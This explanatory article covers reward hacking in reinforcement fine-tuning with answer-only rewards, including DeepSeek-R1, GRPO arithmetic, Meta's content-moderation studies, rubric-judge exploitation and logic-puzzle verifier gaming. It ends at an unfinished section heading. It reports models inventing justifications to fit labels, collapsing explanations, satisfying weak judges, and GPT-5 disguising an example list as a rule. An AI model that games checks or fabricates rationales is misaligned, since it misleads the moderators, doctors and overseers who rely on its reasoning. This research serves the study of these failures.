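# Reward hacking and hallucinated rationales in reinforcement fine-tuning with sparse, rule-based rewards

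## How sparse, rule-based rewards work and what they leave unchecked

Reinforcement fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned to predict text. The model samples several outputs for the same prompt, a program or a second model scores them, and training updates the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers first used the method to make chatbots helpful and inoffensive, with scores that represented human preferences. They now also use it to build reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

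When a task has a known answer, as many in mathematics and programming do, a fixed rule can score the model's output. Training a model on these scores is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The rule compares the final answer with the correct one and often requires a certain format, but it does not check the text leading up to the answer, which researchers call the rationale, reasoning trace or chain of thought. A model can therefore receive the full reward even when its rationale is mistaken, empty or unconnected to its answer.

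Reward hacking means earning a high reward in an unintended way, without doing the task the reward is meant to measure. A hallucinated rationale is an explanation that makes claims the input does not support, or one made up to fit an answer the model reached in some other way. Such a rationale matters most to people who use the explanation to decide whether to trust the answer, such as doctors or content moderators.

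### Scoring a group of outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and a designer can attach reward to every token, to the end of each reasoning step, or to the end of the whole response. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) formalize the difference in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. An outcome-level reward is called "sparse" because every token before the last receives zero and the last receives the score for the whole response. The mathematics examples that the Chinese company DeepSeek collected from one of its own models averaged about 6,100 tokens, and an outcome-level reward gives a response of that length a single score.

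Much of the research on this subject uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from DeepSeek that dates from 2024. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how it works. For each question the current model samples a group of outputs, and the rule gives each output a reward. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each one, which is its reward measured against the rest of the group:

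advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage raises the probability of that output, and a negative one lowers it. To keep each update small, the algorithm removes the benefit of changing an output's probability by more than a set proportion, and it subtracts a penalty when the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network to estimate how well a half-finished output will turn out. GRPO uses the group average as its baseline instead of that network. Guo and colleagues add that estimating the outcome partway through is hardly feasible for long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start.

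The advantage is calculated for the whole output, so every token in it gets the same advantage, whether or not that token contributed anything. Suppose the model answers one question eight times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean is 0.5 and every reward differs from it by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each right output gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each wrong one gets −1. Now suppose two of the four right outputs contain sound working, while in the other two the model happened to reach the answer and gave invented reasons for it. All four still get +1, so the update reinforces the invented reasons as strongly as the sound working.

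How strongly a correct output is reinforced depends on how hard the question is. If only one output in eight is right, the mean is 0.125, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and the right output gets an advantage of about +2.65, the largest that a group of eight can produce under this rule. A lucky guess with a fabricated argument would get that full advantage. If all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and training on the question does nothing to discourage any invented reasons in those outputs.

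Designers usually add a format reward for putting the working and the answer inside the proper tags, which a program can search for. This bonus changes the advantages only when some outputs lack the tags, because otherwise it raises every reward and the mean by the same amount. If the same eight outputs can earn one extra point for format, and one of the four wrong outputs misses it, the advantages are about +0.90 for the right outputs, −0.54 for the wrong outputs with tags, and −1.98 for the wrong output without them. The bonus separates wrong outputs by format but does not check what is between the tags, and a rule that only requires their presence would accept an empty pair.

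Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as compression. A designer wants many qualities in an output (truth, sound argument, the right answer), but the reward reduces them to one score. Outputs as different as a valid proof and a fabricated argument can therefore score the same. In their account, reward hacking occurs when training makes a model more likely to produce outputs that score well but are worse at meeting the designer's aims. They reject the common assumption that verifiable rewards are safe from this, because a reward can be perfectly objective and still measure very little of what the designer wants.

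### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

Two models that DeepSeek released in January 2025 made this recipe standard. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues applied GRPO directly to a base model, which had learned little beyond predicting text, without first training it on worked examples. A short template told the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, weighted equally. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* describes the accuracy score as 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. The team left out any instruction to reflect or to use a particular method because it wanted to see what behavior training alone would produce.

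The rules differed by subject. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the reference; for programming, it ran the code against test cases; and for science, it checked which option the model had picked. The training set for reasoning held 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 17,000 programming problems and 15,000 logic problems. It left out mathematical proofs, where the reasoning itself is the answer, because it is hard to check whether a proof is correct.

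R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to the January preprint. The version that Nature published later in 2025 gives a final figure of 77.9%, according to Nature Asia. Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called the model "quite influential".

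DeepSeek considered having another model check explanations but decided against it for reasoning tasks. According to Guo and colleagues, a learned reward model is open to reward hacking during long training, and retraining it takes computing power and complicates the process. Reward models that grade each step add further problems, because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether a given step is right. The team had already seen reward hacking when it trained against a learned model of helpfulness. The reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

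DeepSeek therefore chose rules over learned judges as a defence against reward hacking, which was reasonable on the evidence it had. But as a result, the reasoning part of the reward no longer included anything that could check the content of a rationale.

The first visible symptom was poor readability. R1-Zero's working was hard to follow and switched between languages, which is about what one would expect from a reward that attaches no value to the language of the working. DeepSeek-R1 was the company's attempt to correct this. Before any reinforcement, the team fine-tuned the base model on several thousand long worked examples, which it called cold-start data. (The phrase is slippery. The same authors also write of an unstable "cold start phase" when reinforcement begins from a raw base model, and a few later papers use "cold start" for reinforcement *without* prior examples.)

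Most of the cold-start examples began as outputs of R1-Zero. The team sampled several responses per question and kept those with a correct final answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more traces in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, translated reasoning that mixed languages into the language of the question and wrote a closing summary.

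Guo and colleagues call the purpose "primarily product-driven". Users find working written in the first person more intuitive and engaging, and R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. The researchers concede that this voice may elicit unwarranted trust, and that the vivid style mainly reflects choices made by DeepSeek's engineers. They also say they wanted a steadier start to reinforcement learning and better scores. The word "faithful" appears in the instructions for writing the closing summary, where it means only that the summary should add no steps or conclusions to the written working.

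None of these steps tested whether the written reasoning had produced the answer. Like the reward, the filter for correct final answers accepts an invented rationale if the answer is right. The rewriting may well have further weakened the link between reasoning and answer. Annotators and models edited the traces already knowing the answer, so even a trace that originally reflected how R1-Zero reached its answer had been changed before R1 learned from it.

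R1's later training did include one reward for the reasoning itself, which measured the share of words in the target language and was added to the accuracy reward. In a test on a smaller model, the language drifted steadily without this reward and stayed stable with it, though programming performance fell slightly. This early case of a structured reward, meaning one made of several parts, worked as intended, but on a surface property of the text. In the final stage of training, learned models also scored helpfulness and harmlessness on general requests. The helpfulness score covered only the closing summary, to minimize interference with the reasoning. The harmlessness score covered the entire response but measured only whether the content was harmful.

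### Guessing first and justifying afterwards

Theorists disagree about how an answer-only reward affects reasoning in the long run. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) makes the pessimistic case, which depends on ties in reward.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action, which for a language model is the next token. Xu asks how the best policy changes when the reward changes slightly. The value of a choice is the total reward to expect from making it and continuing as well as possible. If the reward shifts by at most δ, these values shift by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is a discount on later rewards between 0 and 1. But the best choice can change abruptly, because when two continuations are exactly equal in value, an arbitrarily small bonus for one makes it strictly better. If a policy spreads its probability evenly over m equally good continuations, a tiny bonus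 for one of them moves a fraction (m − 1)/m of the probability at once, which is three quarters for four continuations.

A reward that depends only on the final answer gives every path to the right answer the same reward. Xu writes the reward that designers want as the sum of a training part, which scores the outcome, and a missing part, which would score the quality of the reasoning. A policy can be optimal for the training part and still fall short on the sum. The proof requires that the policy reach a point where some continuation is among the best for the training part and better than the policy's usual behaviour for the missing part. Such points are common in language. Xu describes a low-effort strategy in which the model retrieves or guesses the answer first, then generates a plausible justification that played no part in finding it.

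Xu argues that a flawed rationale matters even when the answer is right, because people read a language model's text, which makes the text part of the product. In programs that play chess or Go, the moves matter only as a means of winning.

The argument shows that an answer-only reward permits invented justification, but not how often training produces it. The theorems concern exactly optimal policies, which real training runs only approach. Practical training also penalises drift from a reference model, and Xu notes that, among policies with equal reward, this penalty favours whatever the base model already tended to do. That could help or hurt, since the model would keep a habit of working through problems or a habit of rationalising.

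If a small bonus can break a tie between equally rewarded responses, a modest extra reward for good explanations might be enough to change a model's behaviour, even abruptly. But the change would favour whatever the extra reward measures. If it measures tidiness or length, tidy or lengthy explanations would earn the same bonus whether their reasons were sound or invented.

### When correct reasoning has the advantage

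The optimistic case is a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It applies to a model trained with GRPO that answers a question many times and receives a reward of 1 or 0 based only on each answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues call a rationale correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Let p be the share of outputs with correct reasoning, α the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, and β the chance after incorrect reasoning. Their main assumption is that α is greater than β. They also assume that the group of answers is large enough for the mean and standard deviation of its rewards to be stable, and that the rewards are not all identical.

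The derivation is short. The mean reward of the group is

μ = pα + (1 − p)β

Outputs with correct reasoning earn α on average, so their expected advantage is (α − μ)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Substituting for μ gives

expected advantage of correct reasoning = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

and the same substitution for incorrect reasoning gives −p(α − β)/σ. If α exceeds β, the first expression is positive and the second negative. GRPO then raises the share of correct reasoning, although nothing in the reward refers to reasoning at all. Because each reward is 1 or 0, σ is simply the square root of μ(1 − μ).

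How strongly training favours correct reasoning depends on the gap between α and β. Suppose 30% of outputs contain correct reasoning (p = 0.3) and these reach the right answer 90% of the time (α = 0.9). Suppose incorrect reasoning succeeds 25% of the time (β = 0.25), as blind guessing does on a question with four options. Then μ = 0.445, σ ≈ 0.497, and the expected advantage of correct reasoning is 0.7 × 0.65 / 0.497, or about 0.92. If β rises to 0.85, then μ = 0.865, σ ≈ 0.342, and the advantage falls to 0.7 × 0.05 / 0.342, or about 0.10. A model could reach that β on a yes-or-no task by always answering "no", if "no" is right in 85% of cases. Training still favours correct reasoning, but only about a ninth as strongly. If β rises above α, training favours incorrect reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail in this way when a model's biases happen to yield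 right answers.

A model's chance of earning the reward by guessing depends on the kind of task. The chance is low for a competition problem with a three-digit answer, higher for a multiple-choice question, and highest for a decision between two labels, particularly when one label is much more common.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier example, in which invented reasons got the same +1 as sound ones. In that example, two outputs had sound reasoning and right answers, two had invented reasoning and right answers, and four had wrong answers. If the four wrong outputs also contained flawed reasoning, then p = 1/4, α = 1 and β = 2/6, and the formulas give an average of +1 for correct reasoning and −1/3 for incorrect reasoning. The second average is negative only because four of the six flawed outputs had wrong answers, and the two with right answers still got +1 each.

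If training only reweighted those eight outputs, the four wrong ones would fade and the four right ones would grow equally. The share of correct reasoning would rise from a quarter to a half, consistent with the theorem, but it would stop there, and half of the right answers would still rest on invented reasoning. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall as training proceeds, but reweighting alone raises it, because flawed outputs with right answers become more likely and those with wrong answers less likely. For the share of sound reasoning *among right answers* to rise, something else has to help, most plausibly that sound methods carry over from one question to the next while lucky inventions do not.

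Their experiments suggest that this does happen in mathematics, though slowly. Yue and colleagues had found that a base model often catches up with its reinforcement-trained version if allowed enough attempts at each problem. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's successes were right answers with faulty reasoning, so they counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They then compared Qwen2.5-32B with its reinforcement-trained version. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the trained model kept a clear lead with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The difference was much less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on a third, which contains many physics problems.

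They also repeated the training run and tracked how the model's reasoning changed. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning began to rise within the first steps and kept rising. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. This fits the arithmetic above, because once nearly every answer to a question is right, there are few differences in reward for the advantages to reflect. On harder questions, too, accuracy improved faster than the soundness of the reasoning.

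The measurements warrant some caution because the judge of correct reasoning was itself a language model, with 8 billion parameters. The study had it grade each rationale several times, compared strict and lenient ways of combining the verdicts, and verified some of the hardest cases by hand. The study also tested only mathematics and only a few trained models, and it lists both as limitations.

The algebra applies to any property that goes with right answers, so it is more general than the paper's title suggests. Wen and colleagues use it to explain why R1-Zero's responses grew longer. They replace "correct" and "incorrect" with "long" and "short", and if long rationales succeed more often, GRPO favours length. Where they do not, this effect can disappear or reverse, and in content moderation at Meta explanations shrank to almost nothing. Wen and colleagues explain DeepSeek's cold-start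 data in similar terms, as a correction of faulty reasoning habits in the base model. That may describe part of its effect, but it was not the main reason DeepSeek gave for using the data.

### Correct, plausible and faithful

Even if training made every rationale correct, the rationales might not be faithful. A faithful rationale reflects what actually produced the answer. A pupil who copies an answer from the back of the book and then writes out a valid derivation has reasoned correctly, but the derivation played no part in finding the answer. The judge in Wen and colleagues' experiments would pass that derivation, because correctness can be judged from the text alone. Establishing faithfulness also requires evidence about the model. Xu distinguishes rationales that are logically flawed from those that are "not causally linked" to the result.

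Researchers have used "faithfulness" to name several different things they measure, which an example can help separate. A multiple-choice question asks how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. The answer key has been left in the prompt, and it gives option B, 2 hours 35 minutes. The model picks B and explains that it is two hours from 14:10 to 16:10 and another 35 minutes to 16:45. Suppose tests then show that the model picks whichever option the key gives, and that editing its explanation doesn't change its choice.

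| Property | What it requires | The train explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The steps are true and valid and lead to the right answer | Yes |
| Plausibility | A reader finds the explanation convincing | Yes |
| Grounding | The input supports the claims | Yes, both times come from the question |
| Sufficiency | A reader could reach the answer from the explanation alone | Yes |
| Causal dependence | Changing the explanation changes the answer | No, with "25 minutes" in place of "35" the model still picks B |
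| Disclosure | The explanation mentions a factor known to have changed the answer | No, it omits the key |

Other explanations can show how the model reached its answer without justifying it. A model might invent a ten-minute stop, subtract it, and choose 2 hours 25 minutes because of that subtraction. The explanation is ungrounded and wrong, but the answer does depend on it, and it may be a perfectly accurate record of how the model reached that answer. Or the model might write that it chose B because the answer key listed B, which fully discloses its reason but doesn't help anyone check the arithmetic.

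Papers use "faithful" to mean grounding, sufficiency, causal dependence or disclosure, and DeepSeek's instructions for summaries add another sense. A good result on one property does not establish the others. Grounding and sufficiency concern the text, its input and its reader, so a model could satisfy both with an explanation written after it reached its answer. Causal dependence, which researchers have since measured on forty puzzle tasks, comes closer to the strict meaning, but an answer can depend on a text for reasons that have little to do with its content. Disclosure tests cover only influences that the experimenter already knows about, usually from having planted them.

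The formula of Wen and colleagues can also be applied to faithfulness instead of correctness. Suppose that 30% of a model's explanations on such train questions describe working it really used (p = 0.3), and that this working gives the right answer 90% of the time (α = 0.9). The other 70% accompany answers copied from a key that is always right (β = 1). The expected advantage of the faithful explanations is then about −0.41, so GRPO would train the model to stop calculating the answers while still writing out calculations.

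## Content moderation at Meta: short answers and invented justifications

Content moderation often requires only a yes-or-no label for whether a post breaks a policy, so a model can easily earn the reward by guessing. People may still need its reasoning, for instance to settle an appeal. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside moderators and more on AI (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). By November, employees were complaining that the new systems missed nuance, and Meta replied that the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people (Harrison Dupré, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026).

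A team at Meta had already tried to train content moderation models with reinforcement learning and had observed how the training affected the models' explanations. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the failures and an attempted fix.

### Three tasks and one label

The study used three policy-violation tasks drawn from Meta's production data. Liu and colleagues do not disclose the policies and call the tasks only Task1, Task2 and Task3. Each prompt contains an instruction, the policy and the content to review, which can include images and account details such as the name, biography and follower count. The model reasons through the policy step by step inside thinking tags, then gives its verdicts in a fixed format. The team trained two small open-weight models from Alibaba, Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B,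 which also accepts images.

Expert labels are scarce. Policy staff start by labelling a few hundred examples, and collecting a few thousand good ones takes several months. Liu and colleagues therefore used only 661, 836 and 200 examples for reinforcement learning on the three tasks in their main comparison.

The models earned the basic reward when their final label matched the expert's. Compilers can check code, and software can check many steps in mathematics, but Liu and colleagues point out that moderation has no "safety compiler" for a chain of thought. They trained with GRPO and switched off the penalty for drifting from a reference model because the models performed better without it. The objective then had no term encouraging the models to keep writing explanations as they had before.

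### From 250 words to fewer than 50

In a typical run, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Many were nearly empty, followed by just "True" or "False", and accuracy soon stopped improving. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking because the model was giving the label directly instead of learning more about the task.

A reward that ignores the explanation could let it grow or shrink, so the reward alone does not explain why the text got shorter. According to Wen and colleagues' formula, GRPO shortens explanations if short ones end in the right label more often than long ones. The original form of GRPO can also favour brevity directly, because it averages each output's update over the output's tokens. Each token in a short correct answer therefore gets a larger update than each token in a long correct answer. Liu and colleagues normalised over whole sequences to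 reduce this bias, but they do not report how much of the shrinkage it had caused.

Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) saw the same thing in a different setting. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, they trained a model to label hateful memes in English and propagandistic memes in Arabic. The model produced a private reasoning trace, a label and an explanation for the reader. The reward covered the label, the format, the length of the explanation and the explanation's similarity to a reference text. On the Arabic memes, the outputs quickly got shorter while the reward kept rising. They got shorter because the private trace, whose length earned no reward, shrank or became empty.

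Kmainasi and colleagues kept the drift penalty, so its absence probably does not fully explain what happened at Meta. Their result also suggests that a length reward protects only the part of the output it applies to.

### Fewer errors in less text

Liu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to grade the explanations for two kinds of hallucination. Their faithfulness grade measures whether the model follows its instructions rather than inventing or misreading them, which they call "instruction hallucination". Their factuality grade measures whether the reasoning sticks to the policy and the evidence, which is close to grounding. They also assessed factuality with HHEM, a model built to detect hallucinations. Neither grade measures whether an explanation reflects what produced the label.

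The borrowed vocabulary does not fit perfectly. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), which Liu and colleagues cite, does class ignored instructions as a "faithfulness hallucination", but it also puts contradictions of a supplied document in that class. If a moderation model misstated the policy in its prompt, the mistake would therefore be a factuality error by Meta's definitions but a faithfulness error by the survey's.

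The measured rate of factual errors fell during training. Liu and colleagues warn against reading this as progress, because shorter explanations contain fewer claims that could be wrong. If one claim in twenty is false and errors are independent, an explanation with fifteen claims has a 54% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95¹⁵), one with three claims has a 14% chance, and an empty one has no chance. The measured rate can therefore fall even if the model is just as likely to get each claim wrong.

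Counting errors per claim would remove most of this effect, though a model could still improve its score by keeping only the safest claims, such as the name of the account. Liu and colleagues do not report errors per claim. They conclude that grounding did not improve and that the models increasingly wrote justifications to fit the label.

### Ignored instructions or invented facts

The team then compared two training recipes. One applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, while the other first trained it on supervised examples, as was done for DeepSeek-R1 with cold-start data.

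Reinforcement learning alone sharply increased instruction hallucination, with outputs that were unstructured, went off topic or broke the constraints in the prompt. The paper also says in the same section that models trained by reinforcement often appear to follow instructions better, and it does not reconcile the two claims. The failure is understandable because the prompt asks for a review in a certain order, but a reward for the label does not encourage the model to follow that order.

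Supervised training beforehand prevented that breakdown, and the models kept a coherent step-by-step structure, but they made more factual errors. According to Liu and colleagues, they gave plausible, well-organised reasons for the label, some of which were wrong or had no basis in the policy. Suppose a model is applying a policy against impersonating companies and is already inclined towards "violation". Because it has learned to report a finding at each step, it might write that the account uses a copied logo, whether or not there is a logo, and it would still earn the full reward if the label is right.

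The team's own point about length weakens this comparison. Models with supervised training may have written longer explanations, and some of their extra factual errors could come simply from making more claims. Liu and colleagues plot the two error scores over training but do not report explanation length under each recipe, so it is hard to say how much worse the grounding of each claim became.

The team also did not alter the reasoning to test whether the label causally depended on it, though another part of the study provides some unintended evidence. Once a model had written its reasoning, it usually gave "violation" a probability close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning had often already stated the conclusion. When the team averaged the probabilities over several samples of reasoning for the same content, some of these extreme values moved towards the middle, so different samples must sometimes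 have led to different verdicts. This shows that the label goes with the written conclusion, but the steps before the conclusion might still have had no influence on it.

### More supervised examples, smaller gains

Reinforcement learning alone did well when judged on accuracy rather than explanations. With a few hundred examples, it often matched or beat supervised training on tens of thousands. Supervised training on a few thousand examples followed by reinforcement learning was also effective. The reinforcement stage typically raised the share of violations caught by 5 to 15 percentage points, measured at the point where 90% of flagged items were real violations.

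The benefit of adding reinforcement learning shrank and eventually levelled off when the model had tens of thousands of supervised examples. Liu and colleagues think that so much imitation makes the model rely on learned patterns and explore fewer other lines of reasoning. This is plausible, since GRPO provides no training signal about the label when all the samples give the same verdict. A simpler explanation is that a more accurate model has fewer mistakes left to correct. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

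A smaller experiment supports the point about variety. The team sampled six answers to each of 677 training examples and kept the 61 on which the answers disagreed. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, against 0.87 for the full set and 0.79 for the examples that the model always got right. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are real violations, with recall, the share of violations that the model flags.)

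None of these results concerns the quality of the reasons. A company that chose its recipe by accuracy and labelling costs might well skip the supervised examples, and would then get the recipe with the most ignored instructions. Accuracy does not always favour skipping them either. On the Arabic memes, which have four possible labels, Kmainasi and colleagues found that reinforcement without supervised training did badly. (They call that setting "cold start", the reverse of DeepSeek's usage.)

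### A reward in four parts

To keep the explanations from collapsing, Liu and colleagues replaced the single reward with a weighted sum:

total reward = ¼ accuracy + ¼ format + ¼ length + ¼ rubric

The accuracy and format parts are the usual rule-based checks. The length part rewards outputs within a target range, to leave the model "room for reasoning". Only the rubric part depends on the explanation's content.

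A rubric here is a list of questions about the reasoning, such as whether it follows the instructions and applies the policy's criteria correctly. In a profile-matching task, one question is whether the reasoning correctly compares the two profile images. The answers come from either a language model or human annotations. They are combined into one score for the whole output, so a false sentence gets the same credit as a true one. Using a language model as the judge also limits the scale of training, because it must grade every sampled output on several questions.

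If each part of the reward runs from 0 to 1, equal weighting allows a wrong label to earn more than a right one. A right label in the proper format but with no explanation earns 0.5, while a wrong label in the proper format earns 0.75 if its explanation is the right length and fully convinces the judge. A right label with a full explanation earns 1 whether the reasons are sound or invented, as long as the judge accepts them. Whether this reward discourages invention therefore depends almost entirely on how well the judge can detect it, and Liu and colleagues do not report how often their judge agreed with human reviewers.

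### What the ablation measured

Liu and colleagues ran an ablation on Task1 with both models, adding or removing one component at a time to see what it contributed. The ranges in brackets are their confidence intervals.

| Model | Reward | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Accuracy + format | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) |
| Qwen3 8B | + length | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) |
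| Qwen3 8B | + length + rubric | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy + format | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | + length | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | + length + rubric | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

Both models improved by a similar amount under the full reward, but the intervals are wide and overlap. If they are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the total gain is about 1.8 standard errors for Qwen3 8B and 2.0 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so a real improvement is likely. The rubric's contribution is less certain, at about 1.6 and 0.9 standard errors, respectively, over the reward with length alone. The results also depend heavily on the rest of the setup. In the experiment with 677 examples, Qwen3 8B reached 0.87 on the same task, and the paper does not explain the difference.

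The length reward alone raised F1 by 7 points for one model but not for the other. Kmainasi and colleagues tried a similar reward, which penalised private reasoning below a minimum length. It stopped the collapse and raised F1, averaged equally over the labels, from 0.58 to 0.60 on the Arabic memes and from 0.79 to 0.80 on the English ones. The explanations for readers came no closer to the reference texts, though Kmainasi and colleagues say that similarity to a reference does not directly measure faithful reasoning.

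Liu and colleagues write in their introduction that shaped rewards "substantially improve model faithfulness, consistency, and downstream performance". The table above supports the claim about downstream performance. For Task3, where people had annotated the rubric's questions, they also report a 4% rise in another accuracy measure. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro and HHEM to grade explanations under the two recipes, but they publish no such grades for models trained on the four-part reward. Their claim about faithfulness therefore remains untested, even if faithfulness means following instructions, as it does in their paper.

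They offer two indirect signs that the reasoning improved. The rubric score kept rising through most of training, after the accuracy reward had levelled off, and the reasoning became more detailed. But the rubric score was part of what the model was trained to maximise, so it would rise whether the reasoning improved or the model only got better at satisfying the judge.

The gain in F1 suggests that the explanations influenced the labels, since otherwise one might expect rewarding better explanations to leave the labels unchanged. But F1 could also have improved without that influence. A judge that checks whether reasoning is consistent with the policy will tend to give lower scores to reasoning that ends in the wrong verdict, which would strengthen the reward for the right label.

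### How models learn to satisfy a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI studied what happens when a model trains against a rubric for a long time. They used medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of weighted criteria. A language model decided whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers against the same criteria, but their grades were not used in training.

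The experiment measured what share of the criteria newly credited to the model since the previous checkpoint were rejected by all three stronger judges. With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both training judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or merely touched on the right topic.

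The problem persisted with a better judge because the rubrics were incomplete. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, the three reference models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to avoiding faults or checking that claims were true. The answers got longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

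The opposite happened at Meta under the label reward, where errors fell because the models wrote less. Mahmoud and colleagues studied answers to open questions, not rationales for a label, and Meta's reward also included a target length that should limit padding. Still, their results show why a rising rubric score is weak evidence of better grounding.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

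judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking then means that training increases the bias term, for example by exploiting a judge's preference for long answers. GRPO compares outputs within a group, so bias has an effect only when it favours some outputs over others. Training reinforces that bias in the same way as real quality.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a partial remedy that leaves out a random subset of the rubric's criteria at each training step. It uses the same subset for every answer to a given question so that their scores remain comparable. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. The method reduces the reward for exploiting any one criterion, but it can't add a check the rubric lacks.

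### Deciding from a written summary

A later Meta system, described in *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026), detects misleading advertisements by dividing the work between two models instead of grading the explanation. The first model writes separate summaries of an advertisement and the web page it links to. The second uses only these summaries and the policy to decide whether the advertisement is misleading. Its verdict has to come from the written text because it has no other information about the case. This builds in a form of both sufficiency and causal dependence, which the single-model design lacked.

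The summarising model also trains with GRPO, but its reward does not check whether the summary matches the content. The reward is 1 if the deciding model reaches the right label and 0 otherwise. A summary that invents a false promise in a misleading advertisement would therefore earn the same reward as one that reports a real discrepancy, if both led to the right label. Ahmed and colleagues recognise this danger and describe an optional reward for summaries that match the content. They gave it a weight of zero, saying that the accuracy reward and a drift penalty were enough to keep the summaries faithful, but they report no measurement of this.

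The two models together did improve accuracy, reaching an F1 of 79.3% for legitimate advertisements, compared with 72.4% for a single model trained by reinforcement on the label and 64.1% for a model that was only prompted. Because running two models is expensive, Ahmed and colleagues suggest using the pair to train one smaller model for everyday use. That model would see the advertisement itself, so its verdict would no longer have to rely on the summary.

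## Logic puzzles and medical questions: passing the check without the reasoning

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* that when a task asks for a general rule, some models pass the test without finding one. Such a task seems safer than the one at Meta because the model must write out the rule, which a program then tests. At Meta the model only had to produce a one-word label, which it could often get right by guessing.

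### Listing the trains

Each of their puzzles describes several trains and their cars, labels every train as eastbound or westbound, and asks for a short logical rule that picks out the eastbound ones. A very small puzzle of this kind might look like this:

| Train | Cars | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| train0 | red, blue | East |
| train1 | blue | West |
| train2 | red, green | East |
| train3 | green | West |

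The intended answer is that a train goes east if it carries a red car. A model could instead write the list "train0 goes east, train2 goes east". An extensional check tests only whether an output gives the right label to each example, so both answers earn the full reward. But the list contains no pattern, so it is useless for predicting the direction of a fifth train.

To tell the two apart, Helff and colleagues rename every train and car, keep the colours and other attributes, and test the same output again. If train0 becomes t7 and train2 becomes t9, the rule about red cars still picks out the right trains, but the list refers to trains that no longer exist. An output that passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one counts as a shortcut. This method, Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, needs only the final output, so it works on commercial models whose weights and reasoning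 are hidden.

The renaming test can establish that an output is a rule, but not that it is the intended one. In the small puzzle, for example, "A train goes east if it has two cars" fits all four trains and survives the renaming. The test also does not measure faithfulness in any of the senses distinguished earlier, because it checks only the output, not the reasoning that came before it.

Some of the lists were obvious, as when GPT-5 Mini answered one puzzle by naming ten eastbound trains. GPT-5 once wrote a list that looked like a rule, saying that a train goes east if it has any one of a series of named cars. Helff and colleagues suspect that training had created pressure to conceal the shortcut. That may be reading too much into it, since the prompt asked for a rule and a list written as a rule is one way to comply.

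### Which models did it

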